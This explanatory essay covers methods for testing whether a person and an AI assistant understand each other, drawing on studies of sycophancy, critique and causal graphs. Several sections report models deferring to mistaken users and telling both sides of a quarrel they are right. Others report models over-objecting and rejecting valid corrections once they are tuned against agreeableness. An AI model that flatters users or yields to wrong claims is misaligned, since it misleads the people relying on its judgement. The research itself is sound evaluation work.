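In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use a system called CHIVE to search chatbot conversations for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then proposes possible causes and tests each by editing the prompt. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a single changed answer may be due to chance. For this reason, they sample 30 responses to every version of a prompt.

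In one conversation, Google's Gemma 3 explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. The input names apparently caused the mistake, since it appeared in 1 of 30 responses when the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic.

Each edit yields a claim that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they drop claims that fall in between. With 30 responses per version, the standard error of the difference between two rates can be as large as 13 points, so the wide gap between the cutoffs prevents many labelling errors. The false claims are not easy to spot, because they come from explanations the agent thought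 worth testing.

The meal-box company could use the same procedure to check whether the assistant mirrors the manager's opinion. The colleague runs the assistant 30 times on the original conversation and 30 times on a copy that leaves out her opinion but keeps any evidence she brought. Suppose the assistant blames the price in 24 runs with her opinion and 6 without it. Her opinion has then raised the rate by 60 percentage points, and the colleague can ask whether it deserved that much weight. The manager can also predict the result beforehand. If she expects no change, she has wrongly assumed that the assistant reached its view independently of hers.

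Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to read each conversation and estimate the probability that a claim was true. For claims about Gemma 3, Claude ranked a true claim above a false one about 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They then gave Claude three interpretability tools, which read a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in words, and the third breaks them into labelled features. None of the tools improved Claude's predictions or GPT-5.5's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly worse with two of them.

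The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. The tool that describes activations in words gave an explicit link for only 0.6% of the true claims. These tools had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide something, where the hidden content stands out because it is not in the prompt. The manager's problem is closer to CHIVE's, since everything that might have influenced the assistant is already in the conversation.

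Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The training improved their accuracy, bringing both close to Opus 4.8 on claims from new conversations. It also helped on a sycophancy test they had not been trained for, in which a user describes a personal dispute and adds an opinion about who was in the wrong. The model has to predict whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, always answered yes. Afterwards it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, never answered yes before training, and afterwards did so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered. An assistant's own report that it wasn't swayed is therefore weak evidence, even after this kind of training.

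The researchers found no sign that a model has inside knowledge of itself. When they trained a different model on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did. Another group had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models on a narrower task, so the matter isn't settled.

Training models to write out full explanations of their behaviour gave worse results. Karvonen and colleagues showed these explanations to five other models and asked them to predict the outcomes of the edits. The weaker predictors improved, but the stronger ones did worse than with the conversation alone. The explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and these were often wrong. A strong predictor could follow them well enough to be misled. An explanation's value therefore depends on who reads it, so the colleague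 should test it on managers like the one who will use it.

### Which explanations help a predictor

An explanation can come from asking the assistant to justify its answer or from *feature attribution*, which changes parts of the input to find those that most influence the answer. Hong and Roth (2026) compared the two in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, using 1,204 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair were about the same Wikipedia passage. They gave GPT-5-mini a small model's answer to one question and had it predict the small model's answer to the other, with and without an explanation.

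| Explanation shown to the predictor | Gain in exactly correct predictions, across three models |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 18 to 24 points |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 points |
| A justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 points |
| The most influential word | −1 to 1 point |

When a language model rewrote the attribution evidence as a fluent sentence, the gain was about 2 points, much less than the gain from a stiff template that quoted the most influential sentence.

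The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is surprising, because Chen and colleagues had found little difference between reasoning written before an answer and justifications written after it, as had Hong and Roth's StrategyQA study. The passages may explain part of the advantage, since reasoning about a passage can reveal facts that also answer the second question, whichever model is answering. Hong and Roth checked this by using one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers. Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points when predicting Llama 3 and by about 18 points on average when predicting the other two models, so roughly three quarters of the benefit carried over to models that hadn't written the reasoning.

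The manager's score has the same weakness. If the assistant's explanation teaches her about deliveries, she may get better at predicting any competent assistant. The colleague can test whether she has learned about this one in particular by also asking her to predict a different assistant that has the same data, and checking whether the explanation improves those predictions less.

These tests all use short answers, but an assistant usually writes paragraphs. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to longer responses in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. They split an explanation into separate points and checked how many of the expected points appeared in the model's response to a new case. For news summaries, 81% to 89% appeared, compared with 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. The medical explanations also applied to only 52 of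 the 90 new cases that GPT-4 Turbo had written for them. An explanation like "include the main event and any quotations" applies to almost any article, but one about a blocked nose lasting three months applies to few patients. Finding out why subscribers leave seems more like the medical task, which is another reason to give the items fixed answers.

### Predicting one particular manager

When the assistant predicts the manager, the colleague can't run her 30 times, because she would remember her earlier answers. Her steadiness has to come from the items she answered twice before the talk. The assistant's score then lies on a scale between two reference points, the typical-person baseline and the best that anyone could do given how steady she is:

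$$\text{share of individual knowledge} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{typical-person baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{typical-person baseline}}$$

In the earlier example, the assistant scored 76% and the baseline 69%. Suppose the manager gives the same yes-or-no answer to 90% of repeated items and is equally consistent on all of them. By the earlier reasoning about repeat rates, the ceiling is then about 95%. The assistant gained 7 of the 26 points available above the baseline, so it has about 27% of the knowledge it could have had of her.

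The simulations of 1,052 Americans described earlier show how little a prediction can improve on guessing the most common answer. That guess scored only about 20 points below the rate at which people repeated their own answers, and using demographics gained about one of those points. Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies of richer "digital twins", language models given many of a person's earlier survey answers. The twins' answers correlated with the real person's at only about 0.2 on average. The personal data helped the twins predict how people would differ from one another, but did little to improve predictions of a person's exact answers. This gives the colleague a reason to report both kinds of accuracy, as with the regression weights.

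Altered cases work for the manager too. She gives the price cut an 80% chance of working, but would give it 45% if many fixed-price subscribers had left in April, and 95% if few had. Suppose the assistant guesses 80% for her current view, 75% for the first case and 82% for the second. It guesses her current view exactly but misses how much that view depends on the April figures. It expects her answers in the two cases to differ by 7 points, when they differ by 50.

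Her answers to what-if questions are also predictions, and she may react differently when the real figures arrive, so the colleague should ask again then. One model scored near chance in the Reddit test, which suggests that such changes are hard to predict.

### The ideological Turing test

Putting the other side's case in one's own words shows more understanding than choosing an answer or a number. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of this ability, which he called the *ideological Turing test* after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Paul Krugman had claimed that liberals could explain what conservatives believe but that conservatives could not do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on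 who was the impostor. Krugman would then do the same among libertarians.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) turned the idea into an experiment with 1,200 participants, 200 from each side of three divisive issues in Britain. Participants gave reasons for their own position and for the opposite one, and people from the opposite side rated the arguments. An argument passed if those who held the view agreed with it at least as much as with arguments from their own side. Mutual understanding was high on all three issues. Participants who passed were also less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational, although the experiment can't show whether understanding made them more charitable or the other way round.

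In Caplan's version, judges look for an impostor, so an odd choice of words can give someone away. In Brand and colleagues' version, judges say how far they agree, so a bland argument that nobody on that side would dispute may pass. Neither version rewards the writer for *holding* the view, so the test suits an assistant that disagrees with the manager. The camps in the AI-risk collaboration wrote summaries of each other's arguments, and judges could have scored those summaries with ratings like these.

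In a related test, Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real American survey respondents and had it list words describing each party's supporters. Readers judged its lists to be written by a person about as often as they did the respondents' own. But this tests whether a model can pass for some person with a given background. There seems to be little published work that tests an assistant on the views of its own user, with that user as the judge.

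The difference matters because a convincing imitation may show knowledge only of a *type* of person. An assistant that has never met this manager could write a good case for blaming the price by pointing out that 10% is a large increase, household budgets are tight, and cancellations rose in the same month. She might well agree with all of it, even though it misses her actual reason, which is that the complaints that reach her are about the bill.

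This objection is correct about a single pass, but the colleague can test for it. A fresh copy of the assistant gets the company's data and the manager's conclusion, but nothing else about her, and also writes her case. The manager sees both versions in random order, edited to the same length and style, and picks the one closer to her own reasons. The colleague repeats this for ten of her opinions. If the original assistant's version reflects only her type, she should choose it about five times. She would choose it eight or more times by luck in about one test in eighteen.

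She could still choose the version that makes her sound cleverer, so the colleague should compare both versions with the reasons she recorded before the talk. The assistant must not have seen those reasons, or it could repeat them. The most informative topics are those on which her views differ from a typical manager's. A typical manager who blames the price would probably expect cancellations to stay near 3% among subscribers whose price never changed. If this manager expects more of them to have left because they heard others complain, only an assistant that knows her will predict that.

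In the other direction, the manager writes out the assistant's case. The assistant may approve her account out of sycophancy, so the colleague can instead give it to someone who has the company's data but has never used the assistant, and ask that person to predict the assistant's answers to thirty held-out items. This tests her account without asking whether she agrees with the assistant. Suppose people in that position get 18 right with no account, 24 with the assistant's own explanation and 21 with the manager's. Her account then conveys about half as much as the assistant's explanation, because it adds 3 correct predictions rather than 6.

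## Testing the AI's criticism of a person's reasoning

An assistant may be able to write out the manager's case well but never point out what is wrong with it. To test for this, the colleague needs a standard for useful criticism. In a *counterfactual critique*, the critic states the assumption that matters in a person's account, what would follow if it were false, and what observation would show that it is false.

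A good criticism of the manager's reasoning might read: "You blame the price because the complaints you see are about the bill. That assumes the people who complain about the bill are the people who leave. If they aren't, a price cut will please subscribers who were staying anyway, and most of the 400 extra cancellations a month will continue. You could check whether people who complained about the bill in March cancelled more often than people who didn't."

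An empty critique might read: "Correlation doesn't prove causation. The season, competitors and other factors may also play a part, so it would be wise to gather more data." This is all true, but the colleague could send it unchanged to someone who blames the courier, and nothing in the company's records could disprove it. Jain and Khurana want AI partners to surface uncertainties, and the empty critique does that to some extent, so a measure needs a stricter criterion. The manager's own rating won't reliably distinguish the two critiques, since people tend to like agreeable answers.

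### Planting faults

The colleague can score critics on arguments whose faults are already known. For example, the colleague could pick ten past decisions whose causes the company has since established and prepare two packs of figures for each. One pack would support a sound argument, and the other would contain a planted fault, such as comparing a month with five deliveries to a month with four. Twenty managers would each write a short account from one pack and learn afterwards that some packs were faulty.

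Two analysts then check the accounts, because a manager may have spotted the planted fault, and a "sound" account may contain a real mistake. *MMPCBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models criticise flawed inputs, used two validators to check source items labelled correct after finding contradictions and other defects in them.

The AI reads each account in a fresh context and either flags it as faulty or passes it. The *hit rate* $H$ is the share of faulty accounts it flags, and the *false-alarm rate* $F$ is the share of sound accounts it flags.

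| AI critic | Faulty accounts flagged | Sound accounts flagged | $H - F$ | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.44 |
| B | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.6 | 1.81 |
| Always agrees | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always objects | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |

Critic A finds more faults, but only 9 of its 17 flags are right, compared with 7 of B's 8.

The last column comes from signal-detection theory. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, the theory models an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence for it exceeds some threshold. The index $d'$ measures how far apart the faulty and sound accounts look to the critic, and the criterion $c$ gives the position of the critic's threshold:

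$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For critic A, $z(0.9) = 1.28$ and $z(0.8) = 0.84$, so $d' = 0.44$ and $c = -1.06$. The negative $c$ means that critic A objects readily. Critic B has a $c$ of 0.38, so it leans slightly towards not objecting.

Rates of 0 and 1 would give infinite values of $z$. A standard correction, used in *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), replaces these rates with $0.5/n$ and $(n-0.5)/n$, or 0.05 and 0.95 for ten accounts. An AI that always objects then has a rate of 0.95 on both measures, so its $d'$ is zero.

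The simple difference is easier to explain to a manager, but it also depends on the threshold. If B kept its $d'$ of 1.81 and lowered its threshold until $c$ was −1, it would flag about 97% of faulty accounts and 54% of sound ones. The difference would fall from 0.6 to 0.43, even though B could tell the two kinds apart as well as before. This calculation assumes that the evidence varies equally for faulty and sound accounts, and ten accounts of each kind are too few to confirm that.

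Raw accuracy is worse than either measure because it depends on how many of the accounts are faulty. If 18 of the 20 were faulty, an AI that always objects would be 90% accurate. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models can check claims about a location, rejects raw accuracy for the same reason.

Ten of each is also a small sample. The margin of error on B's 0.6 is about 0.34 either way, and running the same accounts again may hardly reduce it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each flawed model always agreed, so the researchers counted 24 observations instead of 72, which gave a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate.

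### Right for the right reason

An AI can correctly flag an account as faulty but give the wrong reason. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's stated requirements. They counted a rejection as a "right-reason hit" if it named the broken requirement, and about 98% of rejections did.

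The opposite failure also occurs. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 often identified the essential element missing from a definition but accepted the definition anyway. It rejected only 48.4% of such definitions, while the other models rejected at least 87%. The colleague should therefore record the AI's verdict and its reason separately.

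The AI should also have to choose one main objection, since a long enough list will include the planted fault by luck. It scores a right-reason hit only if that objection identifies the fault. Under this rule, an AI that sends the empty critique to everyone has a hit rate of 0 and a false-alarm rate of 1, so its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate is −1. The colleague should still calculate $d'$ from the plain flags, because the theory behind it covers only yes-or-no verdicts.

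The critique must also address the argument the person made. To check this, the AI names a key assumption for every account, including those it does not flag. The colleague shows the author this assumption, neutrally worded, beside two from other accounts, and asks which one the argument depends on. The author answers before learning whether the AI flagged the account or whether the pack was faulty, because someone who has just heard that an assumption is false has a reason to deny having made it.

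The manager would probably recognise "people who complain about the bill are the people who leave" as her assumption. She wouldn't recognise "every subscriber noticed the new price in the first week", because her argument doesn't depend on it. A critique of the second assumption gets no credit, even if the assumption is false.

Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), AI systems that review scientific papers did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions inserted by a language model, possibly because the inserted text read unnaturally. Putting the fault in the figures and letting managers write their own accounts avoids the odd wording. Difficulty also depends on the source of the faults. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to insert 713 errors into scientific papers, and GPT-5's errors were generally harder to find than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The best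 models at the time identified at most 39.1% of the errors, even with ten guesses each. A hit rate is therefore mainly useful for comparing critics on the same accounts.

### Pressure tests

An AI that finds an error in a stranger's account may withdraw the criticism when its own user disagrees. In a pressure test, evaluators ask the AI the same question under three conditions, in which the user states no opinion, a correct opinion, or an incorrect one.

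For the meal-box case, the colleague can make two versions of the company's data, one in which the price caused the extra cancellations and one in which late deliveries did. The manager's same remark, "I think it's the price", is then right in one version and wrong in the other. Suppose that without the remark, the assistant blames the price in 80% of runs when the price is the cause and in 20% when it isn't, so $d'$ is 1.68. With the remark, the figures are 95% and 70%, and $d'$ falls to 1.12. Her opinion has made the assistant more likely to blame the price and worse at telling from the data whether the price is the cause. The colleague then repeats the test with "I think it's the courier" to measure the effect of the opposite opinion.

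In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on exam questions in subjects such as law, health and mathematics. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way every time, whether right or wrong. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong. Accepting the user's correct answer counted as a hit, and accepting a wrong one counted as a false alarm.

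Two versions of GPT-6 Luna gave in to a mistaken user in at most 25% of conversations, and their $d'$ was between 1.5 and 1.8. Three small Ministral models gave in 53% to 81% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 55% to 97% of the time. All four had a $d'$ below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in almost every time, whether or not the user was right. Every model except the two GPT-6 versions accepted at least 79% of valid corrections, so a test that measured only how often models accepted valid corrections would have ranked those two last.

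Stronger wording had little added effect, but naming a textbook that the models couldn't consult made five of the seven more likely to give way. It also made DeepSeek and the three Ministral models worse at telling when the user was right. A manager who mentions an industry report may therefore sway an assistant more than one who just states the claim more forcefully.

These $d'$ values may partly reflect differences between the questions a model got wrong and those it got right. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models are more easily swayed when their original answer was wrong, perhaps because they were less confident. A model could therefore give in more often to correct users without recognising that they were correct. Using two versions of one data set reduces this problem if both versions are about equally hard to read.

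Basta and colleagues also ran a customer-service test in which the AI was allowed to change an account's email address only for users whose identity the system had verified. Five of the seven models never broke the rule, including some that readily abandoned correct answers. If the meal-box assistant can issue discounts itself, the colleague should test its actions as well as its replies.

### Both sides of a quarrel

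An AI can also defer to a user when no fact is in dispute. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures "social sycophancy", the excessive protection of a user's self-image. It covers 11 models tested between March and September 2025, all older than today's leading ones. When asked for advice, the models validated the user's feelings in 72% of answers, compared with 22% for human advisers, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60% for the humans.

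Accepting a person's framing is similar to failing to offer a counterfactual critique. When statements took something for granted, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", the models left the assumption unchallenged 86% of the time. Cheng and colleagues had no human replies to these statements and compared the models with an arbitrary 50%, so it is hard to say how high 86% is.

Their most useful test for the meal-box company doesn't need an agreed right answer. They took 1,591 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which readers had sided with the author, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view. On average, the models told *both* people they weren't in the wrong in 48% of cases. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama 3 8B. But when GPT-5 could answer at length, it accepted both people's framing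 in 81% of cases.

The colleague can copy this design with the head of operations, who favours going back to the old courier. In separate conversations, the manager and the head of operations each give the assistant the same data, state their view, and ask for the main cause. If the assistant blames the price to the manager and the courier to the head of operations, it is agreeing with whoever is asking. The colleague can see this without knowing the true cause.

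A single sycophancy score can mislead, as the case of GPT-5 shows. Reviewers of this research have found no consistent definition behind such scores. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues identify five ways researchers measure sycophancy, and point out that the research doesn't evaluate whether people perceive the behaviour as sycophantic. Ye and colleagues found that experts reliably recognise open flattery as sycophancy but disagree about softened feedback and avoided criticism, which matter a good deal when an AI is criticising someone's reasoning.

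Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose calling a model's behaviour sycophantic only if the user gives a cue such as an opinion, the model shifts towards it, and the shift damages accuracy, independent reasoning or appropriate correction. To judge the damage, they ask whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different. Politeness and honest agreement therefore don't count as sycophancy, but people may disagree about what such an adviser would say. The colleague can avoid much of this dispute by reporting what the model did, for example "blamed the price in 70% of runs when the manager did and the data pointed to the courier".

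### When giving way is justified

The manager's opinion is evidence, so an assistant that moves towards it may be reasoning well. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models defer on factual questions mostly because they give a user's claim too much weight, and less because they seek approval. They asked four recent models questions the models had already answered correctly, this time adding a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see the answer made little difference.

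Shapira and colleagues point out that whether an update is justified depends on the support available at the time, because good evidence can favour a wrong answer and a bare assertion can turn out to be true. If the assistant adopts the manager's view without a reason, it has given way too easily, even if the price later proves to be the cause.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) test for sycophancy using the model's own probabilities. They ask the model how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred and if it didn't. They use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability the model should assign after seeing the evidence, and compare this with the probability it states. They then add an opinion that the outcome will occur, attributed to a named third person in one version and to the user in another. A stranger's unsupported opinion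 should be about as informative as the user's, so a larger shift towards the user's opinion suggests sycophancy.

They report this comparison for six models, all of which moved further for the user. They measure this in *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. The extra shift was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, enough to raise a probability of 50% to about 52%, and 1.16 for the smallest Llama model, enough to raise it to 76%.

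The Bayesian answer in BASIL leaves out the opinion's own value as evidence. The colleague can use the company's records to include it. Suppose managers blamed the price in 8 of 10 past cases where it was the main cause, and in 4 of 10 where it wasn't. The manager is twice as likely to blame the price when it is the main cause as when it isn't, so her opinion should move the assistant from 25% to 40%, as in the earlier example. That doubles the odds, so the warranted shift in log-odds is $\ln 2 = 0.69$. The excess is the assistant's actual shift minus 0.69.

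| What happens | Assistant's probability for the price | Odds multiplied by | Excess shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| It follows Bayes' rule | 40% | 2.0 | 0 |
| It hears the opinion as that of another manager with the same information | 45% | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| It hears the opinion from the manager herself | 60% | 4.5 | 0.81 |
| It ignores her opinion | 25% | 1.0 | −0.69 |

In this example, the assistant gives managers' opinions in general slightly too much weight, which accounts for 0.20 of the excess. The other 0.61 appears only when the opinion is the user's own.

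Taking the two rates from past cases is safer than asking the assistant for them, because an assistant that considered managers almost infallible could adopt every opinion the manager offered and still obey Bayes' rule. Twenty cases give only a rough estimate, though, and her opinion is weaker evidence than the record suggests if it rests on the spreadsheet that the assistant has already read. A check that needs no estimate is to have the manager repeat her opinion without a new reason, which should leave the assistant's probability unchanged.

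Whether the excess is positive or negative also matters. Atwell and colleagues found that sycophancy often brought a model closer to the Bayesian answer when it had previously moved too little on the evidence, which they describe as being right for the wrong reason. An average error could hide both faults, so the colleague should report how often the assistant moves too far and how often it moves too little.

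### Objecting for the sake of it

Attempts to make an AI less agreeable often make it harder to correct. Basta and colleagues told models to recheck an answer when a user disagreed, but to change it only for an argument or fact that held up. When users claimed authority, the share of mistaken users Llama 3.3 gave way to fell from 97% to 11%, but the share of valid corrections it accepted also fell, from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna gave way less often to both mistaken and correct users, and its $d'$, which measures how well it distinguished valid corrections from mistaken ones, didn't improve.

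Shapira and colleagues found the same link when comparing models. Claude Opus 5 resisted users' suggestions much better than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting them 21% of the time compared with 78%. But it also adopted far fewer suggestions from a credible source, 27% compared with 98%, even though half of the suggestions were correct. In two small open models, switching off 1,000 of the billions of weights, chosen only because they supported sycophancy, also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

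Models have a similar problem when they give advice. Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating, and the models stopped validating people even where it was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" didn't solve this, because the models then applied the instruction to nearly all requests or nearly none.

A critic may also object more when a person shows more of their working. In the restaurant study, Chen and colleagues attached accounts of how an assistant had supposedly checked each recommendation. As these accounts became more detailed, the reviewing models still caught nearly every error, but their rejections of *correct* recommendations rose from 39% to 60%. The rate for one Qwen model rose from 58% to 96%, while two Claude Opus models changed much less. Many rejections occurred because the model couldn't tell which restaurant a customer review described. Labelling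 the reviews removed that complaint, but some models still counted a requirement as failed when no review confirmed it. The Qwen model was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one.

A manager who documents her reasoning carefully might therefore get more groundless objections than one who writes a single line. The colleague can test for this by giving the critic a short and a long version of each sound account. "I found no fault" should count as a correct answer for every version.

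How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how harmful they are compared with missed faults. Suppose half of the accounts are faulty, as in the test, and a missed fault is $r$ times as harmful as a false alarm. If each false alarm counts as 1, the total harm over the twenty accounts is $r + 8$ with critic A, $3r + 1$ with critic B, and 10 if every account is treated as suspect. Critic B gives the lowest total when $r$ is between about 0.14 and 3, and above 3 it is better to check everything. Critic A never gives the lowest total, whatever the share of faulty accounts. Undoing the price rise would cost the company $80,000 a week, while comparing the cancellations of people who did and didn't complain might take an afternoon, so the manager should check her assumption here whether or not a critic flags it.

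## Comparing causal graphs

The manager's account of the cancellations depends on several assumptions, and so does the assistant's. A causal graph lays all of them out at once. It shows each variable as a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second even if everything else in the graph stayed the same. Suppose the colleague gives both sides four variables, Price, Delays, Satisfaction and Cancellations (P, D, S and C), and each side privately draws the arrows it believes in:

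- Manager: P→S, S→C, P→C
- Assistant: D→S, S→C

Both think that unhappy subscribers leave. The manager thinks the higher price makes people unhappy. Her third arrow, P→C, means that some people who still like the food leave because they can't afford it. The assistant thinks late boxes make people unhappy, and it has drawn no arrow from the price.

Jain and Khurana suggest measuring how well a person and an AI are aligned by the distance between their causal graphs. That distance alone measures agreement, so measuring understanding also requires each side to draw the other's graph.

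### Obtaining the graphs

Management researchers have collected "cause maps" from people since the 1970s, mostly in one of two ways. In freehand drawing, people draw whatever arrows they like. In the pairwise method, they answer a question about every ordered pair of variables, such as "If the price changed but delays and satisfaction stayed the same, would cancellations change?" This takes $n(n-1)$ questions for $n$ variables, so 12 for four variables and 90 for ten.

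Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown compared pairwise questions with freehand drawing in *Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field*. Pairwise questions gave more elaborate maps, but participants found the task harder and less engaging, and thought the maps represented their views less well. The extra arrows may be beliefs that people forgot to draw, or answers they made up because they were asked. A reasonable compromise is to let the manager draw freely and then ask her once about each pair she left unconnected.

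Both sides should get the same questions in the same form. Shou and Smithson, in *Effects of question formats on causal judgments and model evaluation*, found that people's answers depended substantially on whether they were asked which causes exist, how strong those causes are, or what would happen next. If the manager draws arrows while the assistant estimates strengths, some of the distance between their graphs will come from the difference in questions.

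An assistant can write its graph as a list of arrows. *CauProphet* (2026) instructs an AI agent to do this before its first substantive answer. The agent must name its variables and explain how to measure each one. For every arrow in the final graph, the agent gives a short reason and notes whether the arrow comes from current evidence, a definition or a guess about the mechanism. These notes would help the manager when she later tries to draw the assistant's graph, so the colleague should not show them to her until after her first attempt. The graph also varies from run to run, so the colleague should collect perhaps twenty graphs and keep the arrows that appear in more than half of them.

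A language model can also save the manager time by extracting her graph from something she has written. *NoisyCausal* (2026) tested how well models extracted graphs from 1,000 short cases whose true graphs were known. GPT-4 scored above 85 out of 100 on the clean cases, on a measure that penalises both missing and invented arrows, and it still did well under moderate noise. Smaller models did much worse, and structured prompts worked better than open-ended ones.

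Real documents are longer and leave more out. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) collects research papers that contain a causal diagram and average about 40,000 characters of text. The texts mention only 87.7% of the events in the diagrams, so a model that extracted every event mentioned would still miss about one in eight of those in the diagrams. The extraction method also affects the graph. *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery* (2026) reports that extracting causal chains in a single pass gives the sparsest graphs, while merging several attempts more often creates cycles.

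Models seem to do better when they sort text into predefined categories. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), the best models matched an expert standard 87% to 93% of the time when they labelled interview transcripts using a fixed codebook. Labelling is easier than finding causal arrows, but the result supports giving the extracting model a list of variables instead of letting it invent one. The extracting model should also be different from the assistant, whose opinions might otherwise end up in the manager's graph.

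The manager then has to check the graph, regardless of how the colleague obtained it. The colleague reads each arrow back as a sentence ("You think that if the price had stayed at $40, fewer people would be unhappy") and includes two or three arrows that she never drew. If she accepts those as well, her approval of the rest means little.

In *group model building*, a facilitator helps several people draw one joint map. This is useful for reaching a decision, but a joint map doesn't record who believed what, and an assistant that defers easily would help the manager draw her own map. *An Empirical Comparison of Collective Causal Mapping Approaches* (Vo, Poole and Courtney, 2005) compares a workshop with two other methods. The results suggest that "aggregate" mapping, which combines maps that people have made individually, works best at the group level. The meal-box company needs the individual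 maps anyway, and it can build a joint one from them afterwards.

### Making the variables match

If the manager and the assistant chose their own variables, she might write "the bill" where it writes "weekly box price". Shaw and Gaines, in *Comparing Conceptual Structures*, describe four ways two experts' terms and concepts can relate. The experts may use the same term for the same concept (consensus), the same term for different concepts (conflict), different terms for the same concept (correspondence), or different terms for different concepts (contrast). Conflict is the hardest to notice. If "late" means after the promised hour to the manager and after the promised day to the assistant, both can draw D→S but mean different things by it.

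Researchers have disagreed about whether everyone should draw from the same list of factors. Hodgkinson argued that maps drawn entirely in people's own terms should be replaced by methods with some common element. In *On trees and triviality traps*, the researchers he criticised replied that the problems he raised don't affect the questions they were asking. It is hard to measure the distance between two graphs without some common list. The colleague can ask each side privately for the factors it considers relevant, merge the two lists, define each variable by how the company would measure it, and have both sides confirm the definitions before they draw. The merged list shows each side which factors somebody thought worth listing, so any guesses about the other's view should be collected before either side sees it.

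Software can suggest which names match. *Measuring Similarity in Causal Graphs* (Liu, Yang and Jalali, 2025) tested four measures of similarity between names and five of similarity between graph structures on 2,000 diagrams generated by a language model. It found that each measure captured a different aspect of similarity, and it recommends using several. Some name measures compare spelling and others compare meaning, but a person needs to check the matches from both kinds. "Late deliveries" and "on-time deliveries" are spelled similarly and concern the same thing, but matching them would reverse the sign of every effect of delays.

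Two people may also describe the same process in different detail. If one draws P→C and the other draws P→S→C, they could both believe that a higher price drives people away, but the graphs differ on all three pairs of variables. Schaffernicht and Groesser (2009), in *What's in a mental model of a dynamic system?*, show how much this can matter. They took two textbook diagrams of a growing company, one with 8 variables and the other with 13, and compared them in three ways:

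- The *distance ratio*, a method that Markóczy and Goldberg (1995) refined in *A Method for Eliciting and Comparing Causal Maps*, divides the differences between two maps by the largest number possible. It gave 22 out of 203, or about 11%, so the diagrams looked very similar.
- Counting shared arrows made them look very different. Only three arrows appeared in both diagrams, out of 11 in one and 17 in the other.
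- Both diagrams contained the same four feedback loops, such as the one in which more sales pay for more selling. On this comparison they were almost the same model.

Most of the disagreement between the methods came from differences in the level of detail. For example, one diagram goes straight from revenue to sales staff, while the other includes sales budget and hiring in between. A simple remedy is to compare which variables affect which, *directly or indirectly*. Price (P) then counts as affecting cancellations (C) in both P→C and P→S→C.

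### Hamming distance and edit distance

The *structural Hamming distance* between two graphs is the number of pairs of variables on which they differ. Each pair can have no arrow, an arrow one way or an arrow the other way, and any mismatch counts as 1. Four variables make six pairs. The manager's and the assistant's graphs differ on P–S, P–C and D–S and match on the other three, so their distance is 3 out of 6.

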